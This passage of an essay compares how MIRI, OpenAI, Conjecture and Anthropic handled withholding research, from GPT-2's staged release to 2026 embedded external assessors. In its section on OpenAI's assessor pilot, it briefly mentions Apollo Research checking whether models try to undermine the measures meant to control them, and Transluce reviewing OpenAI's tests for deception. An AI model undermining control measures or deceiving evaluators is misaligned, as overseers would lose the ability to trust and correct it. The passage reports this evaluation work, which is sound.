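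Sealing documents would have suited MIRI, which feared that its ideas might help advance AI capabilities. Suppose it had sealed a description of a new training method in 2018, and an AI company had published the same method in 2021. MIRI could then have opened the document without revealing anything new, and shown both that it could find important ideas and that its caution was reasonable. Sealed forecasts could also have tested Sabien's belief that MIRI's staff are good at estimating a project's chance of success. The main way to cheat is to seal a hundred predictions and open only the three that came true, so a group would have to say how many it had made and eventually account for all of them. MIRI published open forecasts for some of its research until 2018, but it does not appear to have published sealed ones about its private work.

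MIRI relied on its public research to show what its staff could do. Donors could read Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, for instance, and conclude that MIRI still employed able mathematicians. But MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, so donors could learn little from it about the private projects.

MIRI made limited use of the other method, the post-mortem. A group can write one after a project has ended, when it no longer needs to protect a lead and knows more about which details are sensitive. Donors can then see how the group's early hopes compared with what happened, and how quickly it noticed problems. For the 2017 directions, donors got only Soares's short statement of December 2020.

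## How have other AI organisations decided what research to withhold?

In 2018, AI researchers normally posted their papers on a free public website as soon as they had finished them. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, and called this the most extreme reaction to dangerous research it had seen. Companies had always kept some AI work as trade secrets, but it was new for a nonprofit to withhold most of its results and give safety as a reason.

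Axios also quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, who thought MIRI's step was useful, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. But MIRI has not said how many results it withheld or whether anyone else later found them, so other organisations could learn little from its experience when they wrote their own rules.

OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had written in its charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in future, but it still published most of its research. Clark told Axios that OpenAI was in the early stages of acting on this part of the charter, and that it was worth debating when to keep research private.

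### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, less than three months after MIRI's announcement, OpenAI tried a different kind of secrecy with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others online, so it published a paper about GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime it let some outside researchers study the larger versions. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

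This approach delayed access to a finished model but left the ideas behind it public. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could follow the paper, and two graduate students at Brown University released their own version that August. The delay gave people some time to prepare for misuse, but it would not have addressed MIRI's main worry, that the ideas themselves might help someone build AGI. MIRI also could not easily have copied the method, because it depends on releasing a weak version first and watching what people do with it, and a theorem usually has no weak version.

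OpenAI did one thing that MIRI could have copied. It promised at the start to discuss its decision publicly again in six months.

### Conjecture's written policy

Connor Leahy, then a student, also tried to copy GPT-2 in 2019. He partly succeeded, but delayed releasing his version after hearing arguments that it might be dangerous. In late 2021 he co-founded Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment and raised about $10 million from investors. The following year Conjecture published its secrecy policy, in far more detail than MIRI had given about its own.

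Conjecture's policy covers only information that might speed up progress towards AGI, such as code that trains neural networks faster. It explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture also wanted to hide its use of, or even interest in, some techniques that others had already published, because its interest might draw attention to them.

Staff classify each project as secret, private or public. They can discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private one only with certain groups, such as another alignment organisation. Suppose a researcher on a public project about how language models store facts notices something that might make training faster. She takes it to her project leader or to the "infohazard coordinator", Leahy. They work out what the new project would cover, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and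 who needs to know.

If she asks to make the project secret, Leahy should normally agree, and he has to justify a refusal. The policy also makes a new project secret by default if it could "conceivably" advance capabilities. Staff then list everyone who knows about it and move its existing files to a folder that only those people can open. Where possible, they talk about the project instead of writing about it.

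If the team later wants to add another engineer, every member gets a chance to object, and Leahy settles any disagreement. He can also veto someone everyone else wants, but he is supposed to do so only if he knows something they don't.

To publish the result, Leahy and every team member must first agree to make it private instead of secret. Every team member must then agree to make it public, and a strong majority of a panel of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was considering, among others, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger for this panel, but had not confirmed anyone when it published the policy.

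Requiring everyone to agree makes even harmless results hard to publish. If each of five team members independently has a 90% chance of recognising that a result is safe, all five will do so only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). MIRI had a similar rule for ideas from its closed rooms, but Conjecture applied its rule to all its secret projects and added an outside panel.

Conjecture also settled several questions MIRI had left open in its announcement. It named the person in charge and three successors, and planned to review the policy every three months. It asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and would dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior leaders. Staff could tell colleagues they were working on a secret project but nothing more about it, which is close to what Jessica Taylor had wanted at MIRI.

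Yudkowsky, Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy were among those who commented on a draft of Conjecture's policy. People connected with MIRI therefore had a chance to shape it, but this does not show that Conjecture modelled it on MIRI's.

### Did publishing the policy make Conjecture accountable?

Conjecture's first stated reason for publishing the policy was to encourage accountability. It thought organisations experimenting with large models had to be extremely careful not to bring AGI closer. It hoped that making its rules public would show its commitment to this and give others grounds for shaming it if it broke them.

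Conjecture's policy makes the company accountable for keeping secrets, but not for its research. Outsiders could learn from the policy how Conjecture was supposed to handle a dangerous discovery, but not whether it had made one or whether its work was any good. They would also struggle to notice a breach, since only the people on a project's list know what is secret.

The written rules were probably more useful to employees, who could quote them to a manager who ignored them. Taylor and Soares had no such document to consult when they disagreed about what MIRI's rule had been.

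Critics of Conjecture made two main complaints about the policy in 2023. One was that it gave Leahy too much power. Only he had access to every secret project, so other staff might be unable to judge the company's strategy or tell whether its work was making AI more dangerous. The critics were unsure how serious this was in practice. As a partial safeguard, the policy has another co-founder, Gabriel Alfour, take over if Leahy is suspected of a deliberate leak. But this doesn't address the critics' worry that nobody else knew enough to correct him.

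The critics' other complaint was about Conjecture's new research on "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in human-like ways. They thought the plan was extremely ambitious, and they could not assess it because Conjecture was withholding details under its policy. They suggested that Conjecture show those details to a few trusted researchers. MIRI's donors had also struggled to assess its 2017 research directions, and Conjecture's clearer rules did not solve this problem.

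Conjecture later reported that many other organisations had expressed support for its policy, but that none had publicly committed to a similar one.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

The largest AI companies now also make discoveries that they consider too dangerous to publish. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

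They did reveal that the weaknesses existed. They explained that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. An organisation can therefore protect itself by switching to those standards, without knowing how the attacks work. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

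MIRI had no such remedy to offer. If it had announced in 2018 that it knew a dangerous way to build AI, nobody could have installed a defence, and AI companies would have had a reason to look for it. The cryptography announcement also helps attackers, who learn from it that there is something to find and which systems are not worth searching. The companies presumably decided that the warning would help defenders more than attackers.

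Two companies had each found weaknesses, so others may well do the same, and secrecy will probably only allow time for the switch. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks that its researchers had found with the help of its model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new scheme for signing digital documents. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. The simplified version scrambles the data in fewer rounds than normal. Neither attack affected any system in use.

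The treatment most likely differed because criminals could do nothing with the July attacks but might eventually exploit the later ones. Cryptographers can often tell these cases apart by checking which systems an attack would break. MIRI could not check its theorems this way, because nobody knew how to build AGI and see whether a theorem helped.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have also started letting outside organisations examine some of their private work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would be useful to malicious people and some, such as information about training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. In October it began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

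METR's six-person team publishes its own reports. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. But Anthropic can make the team remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

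A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that the assessors could publish an unwelcome opinion. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

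METR also withholds information from some of its own staff. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about a company's unreleased models, and they refer to the models by code names. An organisation that checks a secretive one from outside may therefore need some of the same secrecy.

OpenAI followed in November with a more limited programme. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

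*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of Transluce's pilot. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other private information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will see the material withheld from the public. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publicly report which of its access requests OpenAI refused.

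*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes further terms of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding makes it look bad. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

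Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics thought the programme fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thought conversations with staff were important because assessors learn from them what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment, that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but agreed that it did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an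 employee's.

MIRI could have given an outside reviewer of the 2017 directions the same right to say which conclusions rested on hidden evidence, but that reviewer would have had a harder task than most of these assessors. METR and Apollo mainly assess whether existing models behave dangerously, which they can test. MIRI's donors wanted to know whether an unfinished theory was promising, and that judgment depends much more on the reviewer's opinion.

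### Safety and commercial secrecy

The table compares these arrangements with MIRI's.

| | Default | Who decides | Reason to withhold | Who outside may look | Planned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Private | Not specified | No specific reason needed | Trusted groups, case by case | No date |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI published most research | OpenAI | Misuse of a finished model | Selected researchers | In stages, over nine months |
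| Conjecture, 2022 | Secret if it might help capabilities | Leahy and the project's team | Faster progress towards AGI | Named people and groups | No date |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Case by case | The companies, after consulting the US government | Attacks on widely used systems | US government | No public date |
| Company information shown to assessors, 2026 | Private | The company | Misuse or commercial harm | Chosen assessors | Assessors' reports, with redactions |

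MIRI's rule was the broadest of these, because its researchers did not need to identify any danger before keeping a result private. The organisations also differ more than the table suggests, because an AI company can lose money if a competitor learns how it trains its models, while MIRI had nothing to sell.

In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the news site Transformer reported that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict their researchers' publications in about 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process involving policy, communications and legal staff, in which most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The former employee added that researchers became less willing to start projects they might not be able to publish. The review gave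 OpenAI's researchers another audience to worry about, a concern MIRI had hoped secrecy would remove for its own researchers.

METR quoted Anthropic's explanation that its redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". MIRI could have given the same reason in 2018. But when Anthropic hides a better way to train models, it may slow down a dangerous race and protect its own lead, and a reader cannot tell which reason mattered more. This makes it hard to infer from a company's secrecy how dangerous it thinks its research is.

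MIRI's motives were easier to believe, since secrecy made it harder for the institute to recruit staff and raise money. But MIRI may also have wanted to avoid criticism, as any organisation might. Conjecture falls in between, because its policy covered only dangerous information, but it also had investors and products.

The new agreements with assessors do more to stop companies from hiding embarrassing findings than from hiding commercial secrets, since OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even when it supports an unfavourable finding.
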